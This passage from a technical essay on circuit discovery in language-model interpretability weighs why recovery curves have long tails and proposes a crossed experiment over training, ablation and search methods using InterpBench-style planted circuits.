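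The circuits clearly exist, but GPT-2 may not use each of them in normal operation. Removing the 1,158 edges of one circuit cut accuracy to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit worked independently, the model should have kept working. Either that circuit needs some of the 96 shared edges, or it works only when the other 30,000 or so edges are removed. The search objective also rewarded circuits whose removal damaged the model, so some of the drop reflects how the researchers selected the circuits.

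Mask training with zero ablation can also create a behaviour that the model doesn't have, as happened with the nonsense pronoun task in the replication of the sparse-transformer work. The same may be true of the three-edge circuit, since three edges seem too few to carry out the steps that Wang and colleagues identified. The team also judged these circuits by accuracy, and 100% accuracy doesn't mean that they recovered the full score.

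Bayat Makou and colleagues got a different result from Pythia models using a search that did not penalise overlap between circuits. ACDC's circuits differed from run to run, but the edges that most of them shared were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. They found the same on a second task, subject–verb agreement, in all five models. The two results are compatible, because a model may allow many alternative circuits while an ordinary search keeps returning to much the same core. Bayat Makou and colleagues' result matters more for recovery curves, because nobody penalises overlap when drawing one.

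### InterpBench as a minimum test

Gupta and colleagues respond to doubts about transfer by arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in a small model with one task won't give faithful results in a large language model. They call this a "worst-case analysis", but the argument treats InterpBench as a minimum standard. Failing it should count against a method, but passing it doesn't guarantee faithful results in a large model.

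The argument is reasonable, but a method could fail on planted models because of how researchers trained them. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench's main models, possibly because their gradients are very small, though it nearly matched exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. This difference doesn't refute the argument, because recovering behaviour is easier than finding the right edges.

A long recovery curve in a model whose planted circuit works alone would prove that search can create a tail, but it wouldn't show how much of GPT-2's tail arises that way. A short curve would be even weaker evidence about GPT-2, because SIIT discourages the contributions from outside the planted circuit that could produce a real tail.

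### A crossed experiment

To separate the explanations, researchers could vary the training, the ablation and the search method independently, and measure recovery for every combination:

| What varies | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Training | Compiled, SIIT with joint sampling, plain IIT, ordinary |
| Ablation | Resample, mean, zero |
| Search | EAP-IG, ACDC, a learned edge mask, exhaustive search over nodes |

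The trained models should use InterpBench's larger architecture, because a tail needs spare components. The compiled model can't have the same weights or spare heads, but researchers could give it the same graph by adding heads that output zero. They should use the same ablation when searching for each circuit and when testing it, because a mismatch could look like a tail.

Exhaustive search would supply the reference that ordinary models lack. A two-layer model with four heads per layer has ten nodes, so there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of nodes. Researchers could test every set under all three ablations with 3,072 evaluations. The best set of each size shows the most that a circuit of that size can recover. Comparing a method's circuit with the best set of the same size would then measure the search shortfall without needing a planted circuit.

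The same approach is impossible for all 110 edges, which have about 10³³ combinations, but it would work for the edges among a small set of nodes. Three components, the input embedding and the output have at most ten edges between them if each component has a single input, which again gives 1,024 combinations.

The results for every planted model should also include the planted circuit as a reference at its own size, because the best-scoring circuit may not be the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several search methods on tasks that include InterpBench's, with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed. It trimmed each result to the size of the known circuit and compared circuits from the same method. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on held-out behaviour than another circuit of the same size that the method had already found.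 The crossed experiment should therefore choose its best circuits on one set of inputs and score them on another. It should also choose them by closeness to full recovery, so that circuits aren't chosen for overshooting the full model.

Comparing the tails of two models requires that they perform the task equally well. Elimadi found a gap in the same direction on the task of completing a range of years, where reaching 95% recovery took 2,000 edges in one model and 8,000 in the other. He didn't count this as a test of his main claim because the two full models performed differently on that task.

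Several training runs per model type are also necessary, because a single pair of models could differ by chance. Gupta and colleagues checked seven tasks and found that SIIT results after 20 passes through the data varied with the random seed. The standard deviation averaged about 7 percentage points for accuracy and 9 for IIA.

The choice of tasks could also predetermine the result. Huang and colleagues succeeded mainly with models that could handle inputs longer than those in training, so the experiment should include some tasks on which models can do this and some on which they can't. Experimenters should also report any programs that SIIT fails to plant.

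### What each explanation predicts

The result to record is the loss-based recovery at every circuit size, along with the sizes at which it passes 90%, 95% and 99%. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Cause of the tail | Planted circuit alone | Best small circuit in the ordinary model | What shortens the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search errors | Full recovery | Full recovery | A better search method |
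| Damage from ablation | Shortfall under some ablations | Shortfall under the same ablations | A different ablation |
| Contributions spread by training | Full recovery after joint SIIT, possible shortfall after plain IIT | Shortfall under every ablation | Training that penalises outside components |
| Several sufficient circuits | Full recovery | Full recovery from several different circuits | A search that tests components together |

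When every ablation gives a shortfall in the ordinary model, the ablations may be damaging the circuit, or the computation may be spread beyond it. A planted circuit of the same size helps tell these apart. If it recovers all of the loss under the same ablations, they can leave a circuit of that kind intact. Spreading is then the more likely cause, though the ordinary model might still be more sensitive to the unusual inputs that ablation creates.

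The causes can also act together, and this is the main reason to cross the conditions instead of changing one at a time. Suppose circuits with three nodes gave these recoveries:

| Model | Best circuit | EAP-IG's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| SIIT | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Switching to ordinary training lowers EAP-IG's recovery by 0.17 but lowers the best circuit's recovery by only 0.01. The other 0.16 comes from EAP-IG falling further short of the best circuit, perhaps because ordinary training created backup routes that EAP-IG ranks badly. The 0.17 drop is therefore not strong evidence that training spreads the computation. Elimadi's comparison of two GPT-2 models has no equivalent of the middle column.

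Exhaustive search won't scale to a language model, so the largest version of the experiment would also need a planted algorithm. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) is a possible starting point. It trains a pretrained language model to reproduce a compiled Tracr model's internal representations layer by layer. This would place a known algorithm among components that already do other work. InterpBench's models lack such components.

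The injected algorithm would be a reliable reference only if the language model used nothing else for the task. Matching the model's representations to the algorithm's doesn't guarantee this, because the model could still reach the same answer through a mechanism it already had. Researchers would probably have to add something like SIIT's strictness loss, then test the planted circuit alone under resampling before measuring any tail.
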